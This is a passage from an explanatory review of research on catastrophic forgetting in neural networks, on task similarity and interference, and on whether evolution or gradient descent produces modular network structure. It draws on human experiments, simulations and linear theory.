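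The match is between patterns of behavior, and nobody recorded the participants' brain activity. Interference can't count as evidence for the match, because it was used to sort people into the two groups. The other measures are more convincing, especially memory for individual plants. Lumpers learned the rule better than splitters, but they were worse at remembering summer positions and at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (75.5% correct, against 90.2% for splitters). This makes it unlikely that lumpers were simply trying harder. It is unknown whether the same people would lump or split in a different task.

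### Modules and the size of the starting weights

If lazy networks already keep tasks apart, splitting them into modules should help little. Two 2026 papers from the same group, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* and a follow-up by Korte and colleagues, tested this with the plant task. They compared one recurrent network of 50 units, which feed back to each other, with two separate modules of 25. They multiplied the starting weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, and trained about 3,050 networks on the sequences from the 305 participants.

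The modules mattered mainly with small starting weights, where the single network lost much of task A and the modular network kept it. Interference in the single network grew as the starting weights shrank, but in the modular network it stayed low at every scale and in every condition. Both papers plot interference without stating values in the text, so they establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

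The single network's accuracy at retest fell most in the Far condition, where Holton and colleagues had found no interference. This is partly due to the measure, since using the wrong rule lowers accuracy by up to 1.0 when the rules are 180° apart and by only 0.17 when they are 30° apart. But the follow-up also reports that interference itself rose in the Far condition. A recurrent network doesn't seem to separate such tasks as cleanly as a linear one.

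Given the design the papers describe, the modular network could hardly have forgotten anything. Task A's plants go only to one module and task B's only to the other, so the network is in effect given the task's identity. During task B, the module for task A receives no input, has no biases and starts each trial from zero, so its units stay inactive and their connections don't change. The papers describe the output layer as shared, but each module has its own 100 connections to it. The only parameters that both tasks train are the four output biases.

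For the same reason, almost nothing that the network learned in task A could help with task B. In the Same condition, the rules did not conflict, so the division could only prevent the second module from using a rule that would have helped it.

The papers also report that in the rich regime, the modular network's task subspaces were closely aligned for identical rules, further apart in the Near condition and furthest apart in the Far condition. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because if each task activates only its own module, the two subspaces share no units and must be at 90° whatever the rules are. Either the routing was less complete than the papers report, or the angle measured something other than the separation between the tasks.

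The follow-up's control experiments varied how fully the modules were divided. When both modules received all the inputs, the benefit shrank and the task subspaces became more entangled, so a good part of the advantage came from routing different inputs to each module. The benefit remained with up to half of the possible connections between modules, but connecting them fully weakened the separation. The benefit also held for modules of 6 to 50 units. The single network had more connections than the modular one (3,100 against 1,850, not counting the output layer), so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its forgetting.

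### Why somewhat similar tasks can be the worst

Holton and colleagues compared three degrees of task similarity and found that the intermediate one caused interference. A theory that may explain this uses a setup in which one network, the teacher, labels random inputs and another, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Two teachers define two tasks, and the experimenter can control how similar the tasks are.

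Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, derived equations for the student's error throughout training when there are very many inputs. In their simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, with separate output connections for each task. The student could therefore learn both tasks perfectly by giving each its own unit. Similarity is V, the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights. Forgetting was small when V was 0 or 1 and largest in between. (At V = 1 the student did forget at first, but then recovered.)

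Sharing did not always help with the second task either. Students whose two teachers were similar learned it faster at first but then stopped improving. Only those with nearly unrelated teachers went on to learn it well. The plant task could miss this later disadvantage because it measures transfer only at the start of task B.

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, explained the peak by examining individual units. After the first task, one unit produces nearly all of the student's output and the other is almost inactive. The student can learn the second task by reusing the trained unit or by activating the other one. As the tasks become more similar, gradient descent tends to reuse the trained unit more, but reuse also does less harm. As a rough illustration, if the amount of reuse were V and its harmfulness were 1 − V, the damage would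 be V(1 − V), which is zero when V is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when V is 0.5.

A small network trained on images of clothing showed signs of the same process. Silencing its hidden units one at a time revealed that one or two of them mattered most for the first task. The more similar the second task was to the first, the more the network relied on those units to perform it.

On this account, a designer gains little by separating tasks that are nearly identical or completely unrelated. Identical tasks can share units safely, and a network with spare units tends to separate unrelated tasks without help. Separation is most useful for tasks between these extremes. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared remedies for interference, and their results fit this view. When V was near 0 or 1, replaying one old example for every new one worked far better than a strong penalty on weight changes.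 At intermediate values, the penalty, which nearly freezes the trained unit, did better. Replay was so slow at those values that resetting the network and training it on both tasks from scratch worked better.

It is unclear how general the peak in forgetting is. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that it depends on the first task leaving a unit idle. With other starting weights, both units learn the first task redundantly and the second task reuses both. Forgetting then falls steadily as similarity rises. The penalty also stops working well, because it rates both units as equally important and so either holds both in place or lets both move. A method meant to protect old weights may therefore work well only if the units have already specialised to some degree.

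In a more recent model, described in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) instead found a peak at intermediate similarity when the units had not specialized. Their student networks were larger and learned the second task through a restricted kind of update, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it uncertain when to expect a peak.

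*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports no peak. In its experiments, forgetting rose with the number of classes in the last task that were absent from the first. Its theory assumes convex losses, which rules out networks with hidden units to reuse or leave idle, so the theory can't be used to test the explanation based on reuse.

Tasks can also be similar in different ways. Two tasks may need the same features but combine them differently, such as judging whether a digit is odd and judging whether it is greater than 4. Or they may need different features but combine them in the same way, such as counting blue squares and counting red circles. Lee, Goldt and Saxe varied the two kinds of similarity separately in wide networks. For a given total similarity, long-term forgetting was worst when the tasks were about equally similar in both ways.

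### Columns, masks and frozen parts

Engineers can also impose separation instead of waiting for it to arise. Progressive neural networks, introduced by Rusu and colleagues in 2016, add a new column, which is a complete network, for each task. Once a column has learned its task, its weights are permanently frozen, but later columns can take input from its layers through lateral connections. New tasks can therefore build on old ones without overwriting them.

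Giving each task its own column makes the network larger. If all columns are equally wide and each receives input from every earlier one, the tenth needs roughly ten times as many connections as the first, and the ten together need about 55 times as many. Transfer also goes only from earlier tasks to later ones, since a frozen column can't improve when the network learns something useful from a later task.

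Masks avoid this growth by dividing up a single network. PackNet (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2018) trains the network on a task, removes the smallest weights, then retrains the rest and freezes them. The removed weights are free for the next task, and a mask records which weights each task may use. Each new task leaves fewer free weights. If every task keeps half of those still free, the fifth task gets 1/32 of the network to itself. Other methods keep the shared weights fixed and learn only a new mask for each task.

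Marchetta and colleagues studied a newer combination of freezing and masking. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained layer and adds a correction that can change its output in only a few directions. In their model, LoRA reduced forgetting while the first-task units were still unspecialized, but it slowed the start of learning on the second task. When they added a mask that kept the correction away from the hidden units with the strongest first-task features, forgetting dropped sharply and the student still learned the second task well.

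That student had twice as many hidden units as either teacher, so it had room to set some aside. Adding directions to the correction improved performance on the second task only until the correction had as many as the task needed. Beyond that point, more directions only increased forgetting further.

Outside language models, researchers are still actively studying designed separation, and recent work often uses this form, which takes fewer resources. Marchetta and colleagues cite several other methods that confine low-rank updates to chosen directions. The tests are still small. Marchetta and colleagues used sequences of handwritten digits and small photographs, and their largest model was an 18-layer image network. Korte and colleagues used two tasks of six plants each.

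### Knowing which task it is

A column or a mask helps only if something selects the right one. In the teacher-student experiments, the experimenter chooses the output connections for each task. The evolved foraging networks with a diffusing signal got separate feedback for each season. In the plant experiment, the plant shown determines which task applies, because no plant appears in both tasks.

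Separating tasks is harder when the same input can belong to either one. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a network on images of a blob. Only the blob's horizontal position mattered in one task, and only its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs cued the task. When the tasks were mixed, the network learned both perfectly, and about 20% of its hidden units came to respond to the relevant position in just one task. When it learned the tasks one after the other, it ended up treating the first as if it were the second, even though the cue was always present. The cue stays the same throughout a block of training, so the network can learn each task without using it.

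Earlier models usually avoided this problem by setting the gate by hand. Flesch and colleagues instead added a Hebbian step after each gradient step to strengthen the connections between the active cue and the hidden units carrying the relevant information. The network learned its own gate, represented the tasks in orthogonal subspaces and retained the first task while learning the second. The experimenters still had to supply the cue.

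Separating two tasks can be hard for people even when a clear cue shows which one applies. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people predicted whether a seed would grow. For one kind of seed the answer depended on symbols for sun and water, and for another on the seed's position on a map. Both sets of information were on the screen every time, and the two tasks were mixed throughout. People whose two tasks shared an underlying rule did worse in training than people whose tasks had different rules (60.4% correct against 66.6%).

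The gap narrowed with practice and was no longer statistically significant. Brain recordings may explain why. In the group that used the same rule for both tasks, activity patterns for the two tasks were similar at first and later moved apart. A neural network trained on comparable tasks also took longer to separate them when their structures matched. Sharing a rule was a disadvantage here even without sequential training, perhaps because people first had to learn which information to ignore.

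## Does evolution under changing tasks produce modular networks?

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found that simulated evolution can produce modular networks when the goal keeps switching between different combinations of the same subproblems (modularly varying goals). Such switching became the leading explanation for why biological networks are modular.

Simulations of evolution with a fixed goal usually produce non-modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* attributes this to the fact that non-modular designs far outnumber modular ones and usually score slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many mutations could connect one module to another that one of them almost always raises the score.

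### Circuits with a changing goal

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits of logic gates with four true-or-false inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the circuit should output true only if X differs from Y and Z differs from W. The other goal replaced AND with OR, so the circuit should output true if either pair differed. They switched between the two goals every 20 generations.

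Of the 16 possible inputs, the AND goal is true for 4 and the OR goal for 12, so the goals differ on 8. A circuit that is perfect for one goal therefore gets half its answers wrong just after a switch, however it is wired.

The wiring determines how quickly the circuit's descendants recover after the task switches. Suppose one part computes X XOR Y, another computes Z XOR W, and a last part combines the two results. After a switch, only the last part is wrong, and a few mutations can fix it. If the gates mix all four inputs from the start, most gates contribute both to answers that must change and to answers that must stay the same. A mutation that corrects one answer is likely to spoil another, so the lineage needs many mutations that don't help on their own.

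After each switch, the lineages that recover first leave the most offspring. Over many switches back and forth, selection therefore favors circuits that do well on the current goal and are a few mutations away from doing well on the other. Circuits with separate XOR parts meet both conditions. Kashtan and Alon's populations evolved a module for each subproblem, and after a switch they quickly rewired the connections between modules. They also reached a given score sooner than populations with a fixed goal. Switching between unrelated goals doesn't have this effect, because nothing that evolves for one goal is useful for the next.

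This is a kind of sequential learning in which the population is the learner, the wiring plays the role of the weights, and each period of 20 generations is training on one task. The modules don't prevent forgetting, because the circuits have no input that indicates the current goal. No circuit can satisfy both goals, and every circuit that is perfect for one goal gets the same eight answers wrong when the goal switches. Relearning does get faster, and relearning time is the measure French used in 1991.

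The modules also correspond to subproblems that the goals share, rather than to tasks, because both goals use both XOR parts. A network that protected old knowledge by giving each task its own module would be structured quite differently.

This effect may not be general. Ellefsen and colleagues note that it appears only when tasks switch at certain speeds and can fail to appear in other types of network. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or how to design neural network training problems that do. A group of AI alignment researchers tried to repeat the 2005 experiment and tentatively concluded that it did not replicate, although the paper's outdated conventions made it hard to follow exactly. However, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* did find the effect using a different task, so it seems to be real but to depend on the experimental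 conditions.

### A fixed goal and a cost on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* mainly aimed to show that modules can evolve without any change of goal. Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks that take eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as an object, and the network must detect whether both sides contain one. It receives all 256 possible images. As in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, the problem has two separate parts and a final step that combines them.

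Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Evolution set the weights, and the networks did not learn during their lifetimes. In 50 runs, selection favored performance alone. In another 50, it also favored a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections when the units are placed to minimize that sum. Connection cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions, so performance mattered more.

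| Median result, or share of runs | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Share of images answered correctly | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from an extra test in which the experimenters took perfect networks and changed the goal once. The networks with a connection cost adapted about 20 times faster, although they had evolved under a single goal. (The cost still applied after the change, so some of the speed may come from the continuing pressure rather than from the network's existing structure.)

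These figures also suggest why switching speed matters. If the goal changed every 20 generations, a lineage that needs 3 or 12 generations to adapt would spend much of its time performing perfectly, while one that needs 65 or more would never reach perfect performance. If the goal changed every 10,000 generations, even the slowest of these lineages would spend only about 2% of its time adapting, so selection for quick adaptation would be weak. In the same paper's tests of modularly varying goals, the most effective switching speeds produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did with a fixed goal, and slower switching produced less. Combining goal switching with the connection cost produced more modularity than either alone.

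Clune and his coauthors also searched directly for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at nearly every combination, including many with high connection costs and little modularity, which explains why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular, so selecting for low connection cost as well pushed populations toward modularity.

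Several controls make this result fairly solid. Counting connections instead of measuring their length also raised Q, as did using a length cost with the inputs in random positions. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not raise Q, and making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce modules either. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also arranges modules into a hierarchy, and that this hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity.

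None of this required interference between tasks learned at different times. Penalizing connections also raised Q, though by less, on a problem that doesn't divide into parts. A high Q in a network with penalized connections is therefore poor evidence that the network became modular to avoid interference.

### Learning "what" and "where" together

Separate experiments have studied interference during learning. In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn asked why the brain identifies objects and locates them in separate pathways. They trained networks on a five-by-five grid showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, with nine outputs for the shape and nine for the position. A network with 18 hidden units learned best when 14 served only the shape outputs and the other four only the position outputs. Shape needed more units because it was the harder task.

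The networks always learned the two tasks together, so interference could slow their learning but could not make them forget an old task.

Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, tested whether evolution would find the same division. For each of the 18 hidden units, a gene specified whether it connected to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both. In one set of runs, evolution also had to find the weights, up to 774 of them.

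Those runs failed even though modules evolved. After 10,000 generations, only two or three hidden units served both tasks, but the total error was still about 40, mostly on the shape task. In seven out of ten runs, the networks evolved more units for position than for shape. Position is easier, so the networks that mastered it early took over the population, and later mutations couldn't move units to the harder task.

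The other obstacle was genetic linkage, which can make tasks interfere during evolution even when separate modules handle them. *What does it take to evolve behaviorally complex organisms?* (2003) examines this further. A mutation may improve one module while another mutation in the same offspring damages the other, and selection can only keep or discard the whole offspring. In Di Ferdinando's runs, mutation changed 10% of the weights at a time, or as many as 77, so almost every offspring had changes in both modules.

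Linkage disappeared when evolution set only the wiring and each network learned its weights by gradient descent. The total error fell to 1.6, and the networks averaged 12.2 units for shape, 4.7 for position and 1.1 for both. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight, so it can improve one module without randomly damaging the other.

Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001) weakened this evidence that interference leads to modules by changing the learning rule. Evolution chose the wiring and the learning rates, while gradient descent trained the weights. With 18 hidden units and squared error as the loss, modules evolved. With cross-entropy, another standard loss for classification, evolution made every hidden unit serve both tasks, and these networks learned faster than the modular ones.

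The squared-error result was also less stable than it first seemed. With 36 hidden units, some populations became modular, some didn't and some were mixed, and changing only the random seed could change the outcome. In *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, Bullinaria later let the range of starting weights evolve too. A typical run with squared error then produced modules, but the best of these networks took about 19 simulated years to learn the tasks, compared with about 10 for the best shared networks, which were trained with cross-entropy.

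Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, explains the difference from the formula for the weight change. Take a connection from a hidden unit with activity h to an output o, where the correct output is t. The changes are

squared error: Δw = η h (t − o) · o(1 − o)

cross-entropy: Δw = η h (t − o)

The extra factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the output unit's response, and it is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. If interference has pushed an output that should be 1 down to 0.01, the correction, leaving out η and h, is about 0.0098 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy, a hundred times larger. A network trained with squared error can therefore get stuck with outputs near the wrong extreme, and separate modules help by making such errors less common.

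Bullinaria checked this with two variants of squared error. The rules below run from the slowest learning to the fastest.

| Learning rule | Hidden units that evolved |
|---|---|
| Squared error, targets of 0 and 1 | Separate for each task |
| Squared error, targets of 0.1 and 0.9 | Separate for each task |
| Squared error, with 0.1 added to o(1 − o) | Shared |
| Cross-entropy | Shared |

When he let the learning rule evolve too, it became almost pure cross-entropy, and the hidden units were again shared. This held for networks with 9 to 1,000 hidden units. On this task, modules compensated for a weakness in the learning rule, and fixing the rule worked better than using modules.

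A good loss function may not remove the pressure for modules in sequential learning, since language models trained with cross-entropy still forget. Cross-entropy makes damage easier to repair while both tasks are in the data, but nothing triggers the repair once the old task is gone.

Limiting the number of connections brought the modules back, even with the best learning rule. Bullinaria gave the networks 72 hidden units and restricted how many connections they could have to the 18 outputs. Connecting every hidden unit to every output takes 1,296 connections. A unit that serves one task needs nine and a unit that serves both needs 18, so a completely divided network uses half the total, or 648. As he lowered the limit toward one half, the number of units serving both tasks fell almost in a straight line to about zero, and it stayed there at lower limits.

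Those networks could also have met the limit on connections by keeping units shared and leaving out connections at random, but dividing the units let them learn two tasks together faster. This is relevant to whether sparsity or modularity helped the foraging networks, because the number of connections was limited in both cases. However, the result applies only to learning speed, since nobody measured memory.

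Some tasks favored modules even without a limit on connections. Bullinaria trained networks to classify pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 in two different ways. When one task had two classes and the other had three, fully connected networks evolved shared units, as before. When both tasks had two classes, modules evolved at every level of connectivity. He found no general rule for which pairs of tasks would favor modules. Interference during learning can therefore select for modules under a good learning rule, but not reliably.

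Earlier work on the same tasks used designs that favored modules more strongly. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto used competing networks in 1991, but Bullinaria objects that such systems are hard to set up without favoring modules from the start. When he removed that bias and evolved the rest of the design, whether modules emerged again depended on the loss function. Jacobs and Jordan got modules in 1992 from a preference for short connections, but Di Ferdinando and colleagues point out that Jacobs and Jordan had positioned the units in a way that made separate modules likely.

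### Gaining a new pattern without losing the old one

In the work on modularly varying goals, evolution replaces the old solution each time the goal changes. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) instead selected for networks that kept the old solution while gaining a new one. They simulated networks of ten genes that switch each other on and off until their activity settles into a stable pattern. For 500 generations, selection favored networks that settled into one pattern. For the next 1,500, it favored networks that could produce both that pattern and a new one, depending on the starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and five had opposite states.

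Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, in one example from Q = 0.18 to Q = 0.39. The genes that kept the same state tended to form one module, and those that changed formed another. Links between the two groups can let a changing gene disturb a steady one, or a steady gene prevent a changing one from switching. Adding a third pattern, which divided the genes into smaller groups, raised modularity further.

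The controls show that having to produce two patterns is not enough to increase modularity. When all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, the networks learned to produce both but did not become more modular. In that case all the genes change together, so there are no groups to keep apart. As in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, the modules correspond to what the tasks share and where they differ, rather than to whole tasks.

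This result is the closest of the evolutionary results to the claim that avoiding interference makes networks modular. But selection tests the old pattern in every generation, so this is more like training with replay than training on one task after another. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target patterns alternated over time, and modularity did not evolve under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes had to change. The two models also differ in how they represent gene activity and in the kind of disturbance the networks face, so the order of the targets may not explain the different outcomes.

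Limits on connections may have helped here as well. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's mutation rule kept most genes at two or three regulators. A later study, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, found that selecting for two patterns raises modularity more in sparser networks. Sparsity alone was not enough, because networks selected for only one pattern did not become more modular.

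The best-known evidence from nature fits both modularly varying goals and Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacteria from more variable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner note that a bacterium in a changing environment has to produce several patterns of gene activity from a single genome, so their explanation predicts the same correlation without evolution having to rewire the network after each change.

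### Which cause is most likely?

Connection cost has the strongest experimental support as an explanation for modularity. It produces modular networks even when the goal is fixed, on several problems and with more than one way of measuring cost, and another research group found the same effect in evolved computer-chip layouts. It is less convincing as a general explanation of modularity in biology. Wiring a brain takes substantial resources, but it is harder to see why an extra interaction between signaling molecules in a bacterium would. Explanations based on recurring changes in the goal avoid this difficulty, but they require goals that share parts and switch at a suitable speed.

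Duplication differs from both because it can divide a network before there is any advantage in the division. If mutation copies a working part of the network, one copy can keep its old function while the other changes. In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues compared simulated robot controllers with no modules, built-in modules, or modules that could duplicate. They concluded that duplication helps parts to specialize. In *The road to modularity* (2007), Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud considered the main open question to be whether modules come from natural selection or from mutations that are biased toward producing them.

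Computational efficiency alone seems too weak to make networks evolve modules. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, started from a finding that large modular networks are slightly more efficient than non-modular ones, but this advantage did not produce modules when he let the wiring evolve.

The causes can also reinforce each other. Clune, Mouret and Lipson suggest that a connection cost might create the first modules, and selection for quick adaptation could then strengthen them. Selection for quick adaptation can't favor modules until some networks in the population are modular enough to adapt faster.

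Alignment researchers took up these theories because they might predict what is inside a trained AI system. If the changing parts of an environment shape any system optimized in it, then a neural network should contain parts that match recognizable features of its tasks, and people could learn to read them. Some thought this was already happening and pointed to image networks with units that detect curves and other familiar features, while others thought that trained networks were mostly tangled. One objection was that a curve detector is evidence of specialization, meaning that a unit has a particular job, but provides little evidence about how the unit is connected to the rest of the network.

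The group that tried to repeat the 2005 experiment had planned to train an image network to read two handwritten digits and perform an arithmetic operation on them, hoping it would handle the digits and the operation in separate parts. They put this on hold when the replication failed, but others have since tried switching goals in image networks.

Gradient descent removes some of the obstacles that evolution faces, such as genetic linkage, but it doesn't divide the hidden units between tasks. In the what-and-where experiments, evolution determined which hidden units served which task, and gradient descent only trained the weights. Bullinaria notes that when a network starts out fully connected, gradient descent tends to spread both tasks across all the hidden units.

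## Can gradient descent respond to forgetting at all?

Evolution can respond to forgetting because it compares whole networks and, as in the foraging experiments, tends to discard those that forget. Gradient descent instead follows the slope of the loss on the current data, and while a network trains only on task B, that loss doesn't measure performance on task A. If two changes to the weights improve B equally and one of them ruins A, the gradient doesn't favor the harmless one.

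When a network learns task A and then task B, gradient descent protects A only by accident. It tends to stop at a solution close to where it started, so weights that B doesn't use stay as they were. But it doesn't steer learning on B away from the weights that A depends on.

Forgetting can therefore shape the network only if training uses the loss on task A again. This can happen when the tasks recur, or when an outer training loop scores the network on what it has retained.

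### A network with three weights

A small invented example shows the effect of recurrence. A network has one shared weight, *s*, and two private weights, *a* and *b*, all starting at 0. It outputs *s* + *a* on task A, where the target is 1, and *s* + *b* on task B, where the target is −1. It trains on each task until its error on that task is zero. During training on A, the gradients for *s* and *a* are equal, so each weight makes half of the correction. The same is true of *s* and *b* during training on B.

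| After training on | *s* | *a* | *b* | Error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, second time | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B, second time | −0.0625 | 0.875 | −0.9375 | 0.1875 |
| A, third time | 0.03125 | 0.96875 | −0.9375 | 0 |
| B, third time | −0.015625 | 0.96875 | −0.984375 | 0.046875 |

In a single pass, training on A puts half of the answer into *s*, and training on B then overwrites that half. B's loss doesn't depend on the private weight *a*, so *a* stays at 0.5 and doesn't take on the half that was lost.

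When training returns to task A, the network has an error to correct, and half of the correction goes into *a*, where training on B can't undo it. Training on A raises the shared weight and training on B lowers it, by smaller amounts each time, while the changes to *a* and *b* accumulate. Each cycle divides A's error by four, and the weights approach *s* = 0, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Removing *a* or *b* then breaks only the corresponding task, so the network has become functionally modular.

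Joint training reaches the same weights. When the loss includes both tasks, their gradients on *s* cancel from the start, so *s* stays at 0 while *a* rises to 1 and *b* falls to −1. A's error never increases, so the separation comes from training on both losses, not from a reaction to forgetting.

Each step changes *s* by the sum of its changes to *a* and *b*, and all three start at zero, so *s* = *a* + *b* throughout training. If the targets are p and q, a network that solves both tasks also has *s* + *a* = p and *s* + *b* = q. Adding these gives 3*s* = p + q, so the shared weight settles at (p + q)/3. With similar targets, such as 1 and 0.8, the tasks keep sharing, since *s* is 0.6 and the private weights supply the remaining 0.4 and 0.2.

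(In a single pass, even two tasks with the same answer interfere. If both targets are 1, the network starts B with an output of 0.5, because *b* is still 0. Correcting this raises *s* to 0.75, and A's output overshoots to 1.25.)

Having private weights from the start gives the example a big advantage over a real network. Recurrence moves knowledge into these weights but doesn't create them.

### One pass and recurring tasks

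The same contrast holds for linear models of any size. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied models with more weights than any one task needs, and assumed that at least one set of weights solves every task. Training to zero error then moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task. This move is a projection, so it never takes the weights further from the smallest solution to all the tasks together.

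Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences of tasks on which a model that sees each task only once forgets almost as much as possible. But when a fixed set of tasks repeats, in a cycle or in random order, forgetting falls toward zero whatever the tasks are.

How fast it falls depends on the angle between the tasks' inputs. After n cycles of two tasks at an angle θ, forgetting is at most

½ (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − cos²θ)

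At 45°, this limit drops from 0.125 after one cycle to less than a millionth after ten. At 10°, it starts much lower, at about 0.015, but is still about 0.008 after ten cycles. So tasks at intermediate angles can forget the most after a single pass, much as in the teacher-student experiments, while nearly aligned tasks can forget the most under repetition. (In the three-weight network the angle is 60°, and cos²θ is 1/4, the factor by which A's error shrank in each cycle.)

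The theory predicts at most a separation between directions in weight space, and it makes no prediction about structural modules. Rotating the axes of the space does not change the angles between directions, so the theory gives no reason to expect a task to be stored in particular connections rather than in a direction that mixes many of them.

Repeating tasks also helps when training on each one stops before it is finished. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, trained a linear classifier for a fixed number of steps per task. Training on one task alone pulls the classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin for that task. When the tasks kept returning and one boundary could solve them all, the classifier instead converged to the boundary with the widest margin for all the tasks combined. When the tasks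 repeated in a fixed order, forgetting approached zero as the cycles continued.

Deep networks behave similarly, though the effect can take a long time to appear. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained an image network to tell apart five classes of photograph and then gave it distractor tasks with other classes and scrambled pixels. Even when the original task returned every fifth time, the network seemed to forget it completely in between. But its accuracy after one epoch of retraining on that task tended to rise with regular revisits, whereas it declined slowly without them.

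They also ran much longer sequences in which each task was a random subset of the ten handwritten digits. The network showed no sign of accumulating knowledge over the first few tasks, but over hundreds of tasks, most of the training methods they tried reached the accuracy of ordinary shuffled training, and forgetting within each task decreased. The most reliable method also blocked changes to the outputs for digits absent from the current task, a simple form of gating. Some methods succeeded without this blocking but were more sensitive to their settings.

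*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found a related effect in image networks that retrained on all their old tasks whenever a new one arrived. Apart from the first two tasks, the later a task entered the series, the more slowly the network forgot it in the next episode.

These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the networks stored recurring tasks in separate places. But they show that one-pass experiments can't settle how gradient descent responds to forgetting in general. Recurrence is a spread-out form of replay, a method developers of language models also use. It gives the optimizer information about old tasks that is missing from a single pass.

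### What alternating steps add

Recurring tasks can come in short blocks. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) distinguishes ordinary batch training, which takes one step per batch, from training that solves each task completely before starting the next. A short calculation shows what alternation adds when a network switches between two tasks after every small step.

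As before, let **a** and **b** (in bold) be the gradients of the two tasks' losses, and η the learning rate. Let H(A) and H(B) be the tasks' Hessians, the tables of numbers that describe how each gradient changes as the weights change. A step on A moves the weights by −η**a**. At the new position, B's gradient is no longer **b** but roughly **b** − ηH(B)**a**. The two steps together change the weights by

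A then B: −η(**a** + **b**) + η² H(B)**a**

B then A: −η(**a** + **b**) + η² H(A)**b**

If both orders are equally common, the average change is

−η(**a** + **b**) + (η²/2) [H(B)**a** + H(A)**b**]

By the product rule, the expression in square brackets is the gradient of the inner product **a** · **b**. Alternating therefore adds (η²/2) times that gradient to a joint step. The extra term pushes the weights toward a higher inner product, so it opposes conflict between the tasks.

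Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derived this term to explain Reptile, a method that repeatedly trains on one task for a few steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the trained weights. The two gradients in their derivation come from different batches of the same task, but the algebra is the same for two tasks. They also showed that the term grows relative to the ordinary gradient term as the learning rate or the number of steps increases, as long as the total movement stays small.

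In the three-weight network, with a loss of half the squared error and η at 0.1, a joint step from zero moves the private weights to 0.1 and −0.1. A pair of alternating steps, averaged over the two orders, moves them to 0.105 and −0.105. The shared weight stays at 0 in both cases. Alternation moves the private weights slightly faster but doesn't change the end point.

This pressure does not clearly favor modules. Separating the tasks can raise a negative inner product only to zero, while sharing useful features can make it positive. Where the tasks allow sharing, the term therefore pushes toward sharing at least as much as toward separation.

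Whether alternating between tasks favors agreement between their gradients depends on what it is compared with. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, compared joint and alternating training with perfectly smooth descent on the combined loss. A joint step of finite size departs slightly from the smooth path, in a way that lowers the inner product of the tasks' gradients. Alternating steps cancel this bias, so they favor agreement no more than smooth descent does, though they still favor regions where each task's own gradient is small.

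They also leave a term that depends on the order. The weights after A then B differ from the weights after B then A by

η² [H(B)**a** − H(A)**b**]

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two tasks. Dherin conjectured that it might be linked to catastrophic forgetting.

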